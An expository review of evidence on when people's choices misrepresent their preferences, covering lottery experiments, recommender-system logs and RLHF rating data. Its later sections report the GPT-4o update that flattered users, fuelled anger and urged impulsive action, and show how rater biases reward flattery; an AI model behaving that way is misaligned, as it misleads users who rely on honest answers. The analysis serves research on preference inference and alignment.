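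Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the result depends on using medians. Among people who got every comprehension question right, the average valuation of each mirror was still wrong in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between lotteries and mirrors was about as strong as before. Oprea also says the questions were meant to teach people, who had to correct each wrong answer before moving on. Error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first relevant question to the last. Only 10% of participants seemed to confuse mirrors with lotteries on every question that could reveal such confusion.

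Both sides agree that some people answered hastily or at random. Banki and colleagues call this measurement error, while Oprea counts it among the mental shortcuts that the experiment was meant to detect.

The median person who understood the questions valued the mirrors correctly, but a minority made large errors, mostly in the same direction, which shifted the mean. Oprea's evidence therefore suggests that part of the average pattern in lotteries is error. But it gives an analyst no reason to discard the lottery choices of someone who valued the mirrors correctly and still avoided risk.

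### When people notice that the copies are riskless

Bernheim and colleagues could check for confusion more directly, because their tables recorded what people thought each bag would pay. In 12% of the riskless copies, the table showed a bag paying different amounts for different tickets, so the person had apparently mistaken the copy for a lottery. People favoured the first bag 71% of the time in these cases and 53% in the others. The counterpart of the common ratio effect was 23 points in these cases and 4 points in the others.

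Choices for lotteries and copies therefore matched mostly because some people mistook the copies for lotteries and chose accordingly. They misunderstood the task, but this doesn't show that anything was wrong with their attitude to risk.

Bernheim and colleagues then tried to make the absence of risk more obvious. In one experiment, they put a reminder in a red box next to every riskless copy. They ran another experiment with and without a similar reminder, using a design like Oprea's, in which people received either the amount on one ticket or the total on all the tickets divided by 100.

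| Version | Lotteries: took the certain sum | Copies: took the first bag | Copies: wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables after all choices | 76% | 64% | 24% |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 55% | 11% |
| Red-box reminder | 77% | 56% | 20% |
| Oprea's design | 78% | 60% | 31% |
| Oprea's design with reminder | 76% | 53% | 27% |

People were about equally cautious with lotteries in every version. With the riskless copies, their choices came much closer to the 50% expected from always choosing the larger payment. They still made many mistakes in Oprea's design, even with the reminder, but these mistakes were no longer much biased towards the first bag.

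Oprea explains the link between comprehension errors and mispriced mirrors by proposing that careless people take the same shortcuts in every task. If so, people who made comprehension errors should also have been more cautious with lotteries. In Bernheim and colleagues' version of Oprea's design, they were slightly less cautious, taking the certain sum 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people who made no errors. Oprea's own data give some evidence of the opposite. But in Bernheim and colleagues' main experiment, comprehension errors also predicted which people would later mistake a copy for a lottery, even though everyone had received corrections.

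People's own accounts also suggest that they approached the two tasks differently. With the red-box reminder, 82% said they had done calculations for the riskless copies, compared with 48% for the lotteries. When people miscalculated, their errors did not favour either bag. The remaining pattern seems to have come from people who distrusted their arithmetic, or who knowingly treated a copy as a lottery to avoid the calculation. Neither habit implies that they choose badly when they face real risk.

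These experiments don't settle how much of prospect theory describes mistakes, because they did not cover losses and involved choices between options, whereas Oprea asked for valuations. They do show that a matching pattern is weak evidence unless the analyst knows why it matches. The same caution applies to the experiment in which people valued "shrunk" payments much as they valued delayed ones. Before treating impatience as an arithmetic error, an analyst should check that people knew the shrunk payments would arrive immediately.

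### Self-reports and the 2008 proposal

Asking people what they want is one of the six methods that Beshears and colleagues proposed in 2008 for recovering normative preferences. Confidence ratings are a similar kind of self-report, and they are hard to interpret, which suggests that other self-reports may be too. A worker who says she should save more may mean that she hasn't got round to it or that she wishes she could afford to, or she may just be repeating expert advice. Only the first is good evidence that her current saving rate isn't the one she wants.

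An analyst can ask her which she means. Bernheim and colleagues did this in their survey, as did Enke and Graeber in theirs, but the two teams' disagreement shows that even the follow-up answers can be ambiguous. Narrower questions are safer. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that it may be reasonable to exclude a choice when the person says she isn't sure she understood the options or their consequences. She is then reporting a possible characterization failure, which the analyst can check.

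General confidence ratings are more useful when a choice has a right answer. In the riskless copies, more confident people were more likely to be right. The same was true of fees in the index fund experiment.

The 2008 paper advises governments to act only when different measures of normative preference tend to agree. By that standard, these experiments don't justify correcting people's caution about small risks, because the confidence and pattern-matching tests give opposite results.

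Agreement between tests can also be misleading. In Oprea's experiment, the confidence and pattern-matching tests agreed, because people who thought they had probably chosen badly showed the prospect theory patterns more strongly, in both lotteries and mirrors. But confusing instructions could have made people both doubt their answers and answer carelessly, in which case the two tests would share a flaw.

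### The cost of a false positive

Bernheim and colleagues argue that the case for overruling people's choices requires a high standard of proof, because a government that wrongly overrules a sound choice deprives a person of something she wanted, while an economist who wrongly excludes one from a study loses only some evidence.

Their comprehension check would not meet that standard by itself. In the riskless copies, about two-thirds of the choices it flagged were right (149 of 228). A planner could still safely correct all 228, because everyone does better with the larger payment. With a lottery or a savings plan, the planner would not know which flagged choices were right or what to replace the others with. Explaining the options and letting people choose again would be better, since anyone who had chosen badly could switch and the rest would lose a few minutes.

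False positives do more harm when they fall mainly on people with a particular preference. Suppose a woman chooses an 80% chance of $30 over a guaranteed $23. She understands both options but rates her confidence at 40 because she might get nothing. An analyst who excludes her choice and assumes she wants what more confident people want will give her the $23.

False positives like this one won't cancel out across people. In the experiment, people chose the lottery over a certain sum in 57% of their low-confidence choices, compared with 22% of the others. Excluding the low-confidence choices therefore makes people look more cautious than they are, and a policy based on the remaining choices would give too little weight to those who knowingly accept a risk.

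## Records of clicks, viewing and purchases as evidence of what people want

A streaming service can't check whether each viewer understood each choice. It usually has only a log of what viewers did. To learn from the log what they want, the service needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how people's preferences produce the logged behaviour.

### The smart pantry

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner never runs out of milk and discovers new foods he likes. But he can't resist Doritos, so he used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly, so it orders large bags, and then more of them. He ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to. The pantry's maker gains nothing from this, because it earns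 money only if owners are happy enough to buy another pantry or recommend it to friends.

The pantry may predict its owner's behaviour perfectly, even that he will finish a large bag by Tuesday. But no amount of data about what he eats would show whether he is glad he ate it. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to a state of mind.

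A common observation model, noisy rationality, assumes that people usually choose what they like best but sometimes slip at random. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to *e*<sup>*v*</sup>, where *v* is its value to the person. Suppose someone has both Doritos and fruit at home and eats the Doritos three evenings out of four. He chooses Doritos three times as often as fruit, and *e*<sup>1.1</sup> is about 3, so the model implies that Doritos are worth about 1.1 units more to him. The model allows for occasional slips, but it treats a mistake he makes most evenings as a preference.

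Judging a system by how well it predicts behaviour may favour the choices people think about least. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered decisions, especially when people have too much information.

### Why behaviour fits many preferences

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that we can't infer what someone wants from her behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action to her, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

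Suppose a woman can watch a quiz show or a documentary, and always watches the quiz show. At least three explanations fit:

| Value of the quiz show | Value of the documentary | How she decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the option she values more |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the option she values less |
| 0 | 0 | Picks the quiz show whatever she values |

The second explanation is absurd, but it predicts her viewing as well as the first. So does the more believable explanation that she would rather see the documentary but is too tired by nine o'clock to start it. Another year of viewing records wouldn't show which explanation is right, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

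Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner. By this measure, the three explanations in the table are close to the simplest possible, because a short program can construct each of them from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments, that a realistic account would be longer, since it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice. Reversing both the values and the decision rule always produces an explanation of about the same length, so simplicity can't rule out that she wants the opposite of what we think she wants. These results assume a reasonable programming language.

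Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learning system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or how sensibly they choose. Present bias raised the same difficulty, since the same equations fit whether the plan or the impulse is the mistake. Even a comprehension check needs such an assumption, because answering a question is also behaviour. But it is much safer to assume that people mean their answers to a factual question than that they want whatever they click.

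*Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's error as the difference between what she chose and what she would have chosen after carefully considering the information she had. Taking choices at face value assumes that this error is zero, while changing a default to raise saving assumes that most people's errors are in the same direction. Designers of recommender systems implicitly assume that errors average zero among similar people facing similar options. If similar viewers watch an average of 40 minutes more each night than they would on reflection, a system that learns from their viewing will count the extra 40 minutes as something they want.

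### Looking for the markers in a log

The five markers can supply some of the missing assumptions, if the log records the circumstances of each choice. It usually does so only in part:

| Marker | What a log may hold | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | Autoplay, unchanged settings | What users do under another default |
| Complexity | Length of the menu | Which options users noticed and understood |
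| Limited experience | Age of the account | What users expected, and experience gained elsewhere |
| Third-party marketing | Sponsored or recommended placement | What users would choose without the promotion |
| Present and future | Watch lists and later viewing | Plans that users never entered |

Most logs record what people do under only one default. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that learns from workers' retirement savings. Workers save more if contributions come out of future pay rises than if they reduce present income, so the algorithm infers that workers want to save a lot under the first scheme and little under the second. Data from one scheme alone can't show how much the scheme affected saving. A video service could measure the effect of autoplay by turning it off for a random half of new accounts. Deleting every autoplayed video from the log would leave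 only data from people who actively choose videos, and they may want different things from everyone else.

A website can easily record how many options it showed someone, but people rarely consider all of them. They tend to click search results near the top of the page even when a lower result would suit them better. Kleinberg and colleagues describe how researchers measured this "position bias" by tracking people's eyes. Designers then allowed for it when they used clicks to rank results, treating a click on the tenth result as stronger evidence than a click on the first. The correction improved search engines without anyone having to work out everything a searcher had in mind.

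The age of an account is a poor measure of experience, because a new user may have spent years on a rival service and someone with a ten-year-old account may never have tried jazz. People tend to explore too little, so their past choices make them look fonder of the familiar than they are. A system that recommends more of the same gives them even less chance to find out what else they like.

A log can label sponsored items, but the platform's own recommendations also promote some options over others. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people chose songs by unknown artists from lists ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that gained an early lead became more visible and attracted more downloads. The same song could do well in one group and badly in another with the same set-up, and a control group's judgments of quality were a poor guide to popularity. Download counts therefore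 partly reflected earlier rankings.

Logs sometimes record plans as well as actions. According to Morewedge and colleagues, Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream lowbrow ones. A system trained only on streaming would learn nothing from the lists. But we can't assume that the lists show what users want. Adding a film takes little effort, and someone may save a three-hour drama because she would like to see it one day, not because she plans to watch it tonight. Even if she did plan to watch it tonight, the log doesn't show whether her plan or her later choice was better for her.

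### Facebook's quick and slow choices

A log may also record how quickly people choose. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether algorithms pick up more prejudice from hurried choices than from careful ones. In their first experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned the recommenders names that suggested their race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, and the rest had 15 minutes and a slower clock.

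Hurried participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, compared with 1.4 points for unhurried participants. An algorithm trained on the hurried choices ranked films from own-group recommenders 2.7 places above the rest. When trained on the unhurried choices, it ranked them about 1 place above the rest.

The second experiment, with 753 white men, is less convincing. Favouritism was 0.5 points among hurried participants and 0.8 points among the others, and both figures could be due to chance. Yet the algorithms favoured own-group recommenders by 3.3 places after training on hurried choices and by 1.9 places after training on unhurried ones. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over similar cases, which makes a faint pattern easier to detect, and that ranking can turn a small difference in predicted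 clicks into several places. This explains how an algorithm can show a bias that is hard to see in people's choices, but not why the bias was larger after training on hurried choices, since hurried participants showed no more favouritism than the others.

The researchers then examined two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranks posts by a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. In a survey of 300 people, respondents said they took more care over adding a friend than over reacting to a post. For 662 American users, the researchers recorded the first 60 posts in News Feed and asked how much the user wanted to see each post by a person. Among posts that users wanted equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. For the 436 users whose friend suggestions they recorded, the researchers detected no favouritism towards people of the user's own race.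 A study of 200 users in India gave similar results for Hindus and Muslims, with a gap of 1.11 places in News Feed.

For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each user had liked or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 59.9% of these, compared with 50.5% of the first ten posts in News Feed and 44.7% of the ten posts that users most wanted to see. An algorithm that learned only from likes and comments would therefore overstate how much users wanted to see posts by people of their own race.

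These audits give stronger evidence that News Feed departs from what users say they want than that haste causes the departure. Agan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see how either algorithm works and that the two differ in other ways. The benchmarks also differed, since users rated how much they wanted to see each post but only how familiar each suggested friend was.

### Taking a break from Facebook

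Morewedge and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users reported greater well-being and used Facebook 22% less afterwards. Morewedge and colleagues infer that part of their earlier use was habit. Kleinberg and colleagues cite two other randomised experiments, by Tromholt in 2016 and by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in *Digital Addiction* (2022), as evidence that people become happier when they disconnect from social media.

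A log from before the break would have predicted well what these users would do if nobody intervened, but it would have overstated how much they wanted Facebook once the habit had weakened. The 22% drop doesn't show how much of their earlier use was a mistake, because some of the remaining use may also have been habit, and some people may have used Facebook less because they had found other things to do. Well-being is also just one of the things people care about. A man might accept a slightly lower mood to keep up with his family.

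### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply to them, share them, spend at least two minutes on them, or engage in other ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

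Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower, and that selection expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm chooses their tweets. Someone looking only at time spent would conclude that users preferred the algorithm's selection, but users' ratings give that conclusion little support and, for political tweets, contradict it.

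Milli and colleagues then ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This may be bad for politics, but the answers could still reflect what users want, because people may prefer their own side's tweets even after thinking about it. In the Facebook audits, by contrast, users' answers showed little favouritism by race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalties may be more deliberate than other group biases. They also had few tweets to rank for each person, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them. A larger pool might have contained civil tweets from the other side that users would have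 liked.

A more recent experiment suggests that platforms can change what they promote without reducing users' enjoyment. Researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed, and a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post very often (Northwestern University, 2026). They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The third feed reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving enjoyment.

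### Proposals for correcting the log

In their 2023 proposal, Morewedge and colleagues apply the distinction between revealed and normative preferences to the design of algorithms. They want designers to use audits and experiments to find where the two differ, compare new users with experienced ones, and observe behaviour over longer periods. Designers could also use survey answers, search queries and how fast people interact with a page.

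They also suggest training algorithms on people who decide well or are in a desirable state, such as safe drivers or happy users. This needs more caution, because happy users may enjoy different things from unhappy ones, and what they watch may not be why they are happy. A designer who learns only from safe drivers has also decided how other drivers should weigh safety against speed.

Agan and colleagues propose correcting predicted click rates with survey answers, which are needed from only a small sample of users. Suppose the people in the sample click on 30% of angry posts but say they want to see only 10%, and click on 20% of posts about their hobbies but say they want to see 25%. A platform that ranks by clicks will put the angry posts first. If it subtracts 20 points from the predicted click rate for angry posts and adds 5 points for hobby posts, the hobby posts will rank first, with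 25% to the angry posts' 10%.

The platform can apply the same correction to users it never surveyed if similar people and posts show similar gaps. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate this with the pantry. If a survey finds that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week but teenage athletes mostly don't, the designer can correct the orders of other 50-year-olds and leave teenage athletes' orders unchanged.

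Without survey answers, a platform could compare quick behaviour with slower behaviour. If people pause over a certain kind of post but hardly ever read it to the end, their pauses may reflect curiosity more than interest. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that slower behaviour is less prone to bias but not free of it. To estimate what people would do with still more thought, a designer needs a mathematical model of how the bias shrinks, but psychologists can usually say only that it does. Slow behaviour can also mislead for other reasons, as when a man spends ten minutes writing an angry comment under a post he wishes he had never seen.

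Ludwig and colleagues propose giving a small random sample of users more information and suggestions, and seeing who changes their choices. People who have already reached a considered judgement should change less. But someone may follow a suggestion without understanding her options any better, so giving information alone would be a better test.

### Asking users instead

Many of these corrections treat what users say as the standard for judging what they do. Morewedge and colleagues themselves oppose replacing behaviour entirely with stated preferences. People can often say that they prefer nachos to salad, but not why.

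In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much they wanted such posts in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not engage significantly more with such posts while scrolling.

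The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have it. They also told participants to react instinctively in the first task and to think about an ideal feed in the second, which probably made the gap larger. The study is still useful evidence that the same person can give different answers to a quick test and a slower one.

In follow-up interviews, participants arranged posts for one of three invented people, such as a young conservative or an activist. On average, their feeds resembled a ranking by total engagement less than random orderings did. They put trustworthy sources near the top and included a mix of political views, unlike the Twitter feeds based on users' ratings. But the participants were choosing for someone else, so they may have picked what they thought a person ought to read.

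*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found that people can be wrong about what drives their choices. The researchers showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI system help them answer. The emails differed in urgency, the effort needed to reply, the importance of the sender, and whether the request was routine. Across 750 comparisons, people tended to want help with replies that took more effort, and urgency had no overall effect. But when they were asked to rank the four factors, they put urgency first on average, slightly ahead of effort.

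Lai and colleagues then tried to predict the choices with different weights on the four factors:

| Source of the weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type of request | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| What people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

They conclude that designers should learn from behaviour and not from surveys. The differences in accuracy are small, however, and the comparison favours the weights based on behaviour, since Lai and colleagues derived them from the same choices they used in the test. More importantly, the test measures how well each set of weights predicts choices, not whether those choices are good for people. By this standard, the smart pantry would do better than its owner's account of how many Doritos he wants, because it would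 better predict how many he eats.

The study is a good reason not to rely on people's explanations of their choices. People cited urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave right after choosing, but in 66% of their comments at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that meeting a deadline sounds more professional than avoiding effort. A designer could avoid this problem by asking about particular outcomes. For example, the designer could ask someone who has sent an email that an AI system helped to write whether she was glad of the help, which she can answer without knowing why she wanted it.

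Users can also tell a platform what they want through their behaviour, which makes a log harder to interpret. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who decides deliberately whether to start something but continues on impulse. For example, a woman might want calm music while she works but also love a singer whose songs distract her. Once she starts, she listens to the singer for an average of 60 minutes and to calm music for an average of 20. A service that maximises listening time will offer her the singer unless she turns the singer down more than two-thirds of the time, because one-third of 60 minutes is 20.

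Each time she refuses a song, she misses music she would have enjoyed, so steering the service is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. An analyst who took her refusals at face value would wrongly conclude that she dislikes the singer. Shirali shows that users need much less foresight if they can send a signal that takes a little effort and brings them no direct benefit, such as an extra click on a button. The listener could then play the singer's songs and still let the service know that she would rather have something else.

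## Human ratings used to train language models

Companies that build chatbots can infer what people want from logs, but they can also show someone two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on these judgements. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, a company trains a language model to follow instructions. Next, it collects comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, it adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well.

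Unlike a saver or a shopper, a rater usually chooses for somebody else, and she is often given written instructions about what makes an answer good. Her choice can therefore be poor evidence of what users want even if she makes no mistake. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on an observation model that gives the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B:

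P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), which turns any number into a probability. The parameter β is the rater's assumed reliability. If A scores 2 points more than B, a rater with a β of 1 picks A 88% of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 picks it only 55% of the time. This is the noisy rationality model used to infer how much a man valued Doritos from how often he ate them, applied to two options. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that economists call this formula the binary logit.

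Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If three out of four raters pick A and β is 1, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 1.1, the same as for the Doritos.

Developers typically use the same β for every comparison. Its value then doesn't affect which answer scores higher, because halving β doubles the score gap that best fits the choices. β matters only when it varies between comparisons.

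Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods assume a true reward, which people's choices reflect with some noise. These methods don't model errors that many raters share separately, so those errors end up in the scores given to answers. They also don't distinguish disagreement between raters from indecision within each rater. If 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones, short answers get the higher score, just as they would if every rater picked them 60% of the time. A language model trained hard on that score will give short answers to everyone.

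### How the markers appear in rating work

Raters rarely have a default option, so they have to make an active choice. This prevents them from keeping a default through inertia, but it also produces answers from people who have no view. Lambert notes that some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties because it has no midpoint. Developers then commonly reduce each answer to a win or loss, so "slightly better" counts as much as "much better".

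For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers asked people to compare answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, as would happen if everyone had a usual choice and departed from it one time in five (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The figure was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some people may have switched to "about the same", which the scale allowed. Still, the researchers thought the weaker preferences were too unstable to use, so they trained and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

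Some pairs of replies may have no right order. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses options that are neither better than one another nor equally good. Suppose a woman asks whether to move abroad or stay near her sick father, and a rater can't rank a candid reply against a consoling one. If the replies were equally good, correcting a small slip in the candid one would make it better than the consoling one. If the rater still can't rank them after the correction, they were not equally good. A reward model can't represent this, because it gives each reply a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

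Raters can report such cases if the rating form lets them. The annotators for *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) could choose a tie, say that both answers were bad, or say that they could not judge.

Complexity is common in rating work because many answers are long or technical. A rater with a few minutes to compare two essays on tax law can't check every claim, so she is likely to rely on whatever is easy to see. Lambert warns that raters can favour longer answers and certain formatting, and can be influenced too much by the opening words. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions time pressure and adds that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong. If most raters take the same shortcut, collecting more ratings won't average out its effect.

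Lambert says that a bias towards length is easier to detect and reduce in training than a bias towards flattery. This is partly because anyone can count words. But some answers are better for being long, so a developer who penalises length still has to decide how long raters ought to want answers to be.

Raters also work outside their own fields. A person with no medical training may have to compare two answers about drug interactions, and she will probably never learn whether anybody followed the advice. After a thousand comparisons she may be quick and consistent without finding out which answers were right. Hiring specialists would help, but they are scarce. Lambert reports that companies have to book data work in mathematics and programming weeks ahead.

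Flattery in an answer can act as marketing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. If flattering answers win more comparisons, they get higher scores, and training makes them more common, whether or not anyone intends it.

Preferring flattery is not always a mistake. A man who shows a chatbot his poem may want encouragement and know he is getting it, much as a Coke drinker may enjoy the label. But a woman who asks about her business plan and takes the praise for an honest assessment is wrong about what she has received. A researcher could tell her that the chatbot praises nearly every plan and see whether she still prefers that answer.

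The remaining marker, choice between the present and the future, applies because people usually rate an answer before they know its results. The woman will probably click the thumbs-up button long before her business succeeds or fails.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

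Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and began a full rollback on Monday.

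The clicks used in training and the trial with users both depended heavily on what people thought of an answer soon after reading it, so they were less independent as evidence than they looked. If immediate approval is a poor guide to what helps people, both were likely to mislead in the same direction. The expert testers instead compared the model with written principles about how it should behave.

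This case doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of users and more recent data. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This plan resembles the 2008 paper's proposal to trust people's choices after long experience, and it has similar weaknesses. Users who disliked the flattery may have left, and those who stayed may have come to expect it. Answers to a more specific question would be better evidence. For example, a week after ChatGPT helped a man write an angry letter to his brother, OpenAI could ask him whether he sent it and, if so, whether he is glad he did.

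### What raters believe about the system

A comparison also depends on what the rater thinks the trained system will be able to do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road well away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while one who expects it to swerve now and then will prefer the longer road, even if they agree completely about how to weigh speed against safety.

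Dandekar and colleagues tested how raters' wrong beliefs about an agent affect its performance, using a simulated grid with a goal and two cliffs. When artificial raters trained an agent that always moved as intended, it earned an average of 7.9 points if they knew this and 3.5 if they thought it moved at random half the time. An agent that really did move at random half the time averaged −7.4 points if the raters knew this and −8.5 if they thought it always moved as intended. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but not in every case.

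The researchers then tested whether beliefs affect human raters. They showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well, others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously. People who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving.

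The effect was small, and neither group differed detectably from the people who saw no video. The researchers left out 113 of the 259 participants after quality checks and used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence. The study, which involved cars rather than chatbots, is therefore modest evidence that beliefs matter.

This may be the easiest error in rating work to correct without assuming what raters want. A developer can tell raters what the system can't do, or show them examples of its current behaviour, without knowing which clip they ought to prefer. The examples have to be typical, though, because showing only crashes would manipulate the raters.

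### The state of the rater

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that a rater's state of mind may affect her choices too. If she picks the more comforting of two answers because she is exhausted, her exhaustion is part of the frame, just as Norman's hunger is when he orders next week's lunch.

*When Choices Are Unreliable Guides to What People Want* suggests that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper has no direct evidence of this. Most reports of strain concern people who moderate or label harmful content, and public sources don't show how often these people also compare chatbot answers.

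Their arithmetic shows why more raters might not help. Suppose rested raters split evenly between two answers, but a fifth of the ratings come from people under strain, who pick the comforting answer 65% of the time. The comforting answer wins 53% of comparisons (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 65%), however many people take part. With a β of 1, its score is 0.12 higher than the other's.

Training can make this small gap matter more. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. In the ideal case, a gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by *e*<sup>0.12/λ</sup>, where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

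If raters' states varied independently around a normal level, their effects on the ratings would mostly cancel out. A company could test whether they vary this way by checking if the same rater's choices drift during a long session or after a run of distressing conversations. It would have to account for changes in topics and instructions, which could cause similar drift.

### Testing raters for consistency

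A company that suspects its ratings could ask people the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should do this before they worry about how to combine the ratings of people who disagree. They divide ratings into four types:

- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no view but has to give an answer.
- A constructed preference is a view that someone forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind.
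- A measurement artifact results from a fault in the process, such as a rater misreading the task.
- A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled.

To tell them apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, change the order of the options, or compare a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value.

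They tried the first of these tests on PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which one person rated the same answer to the same question at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

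These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases. The classification also depends partly on the researchers' view of the content. They classified the scores for the greeting as non-attitudes because they thought a greeting gives people no basis for a preference. That assumption is reasonable for "Hello" but would be riskier for a joke or a condolence message.

The rewording test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. When two requests meant the same thing, the same person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

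The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters judged requests to be an average of 13 points more harmful than the other half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. A company that trained a chatbot to refuse harmful requests could therefore get a noticeably different chatbot depending on whose ratings it kept.

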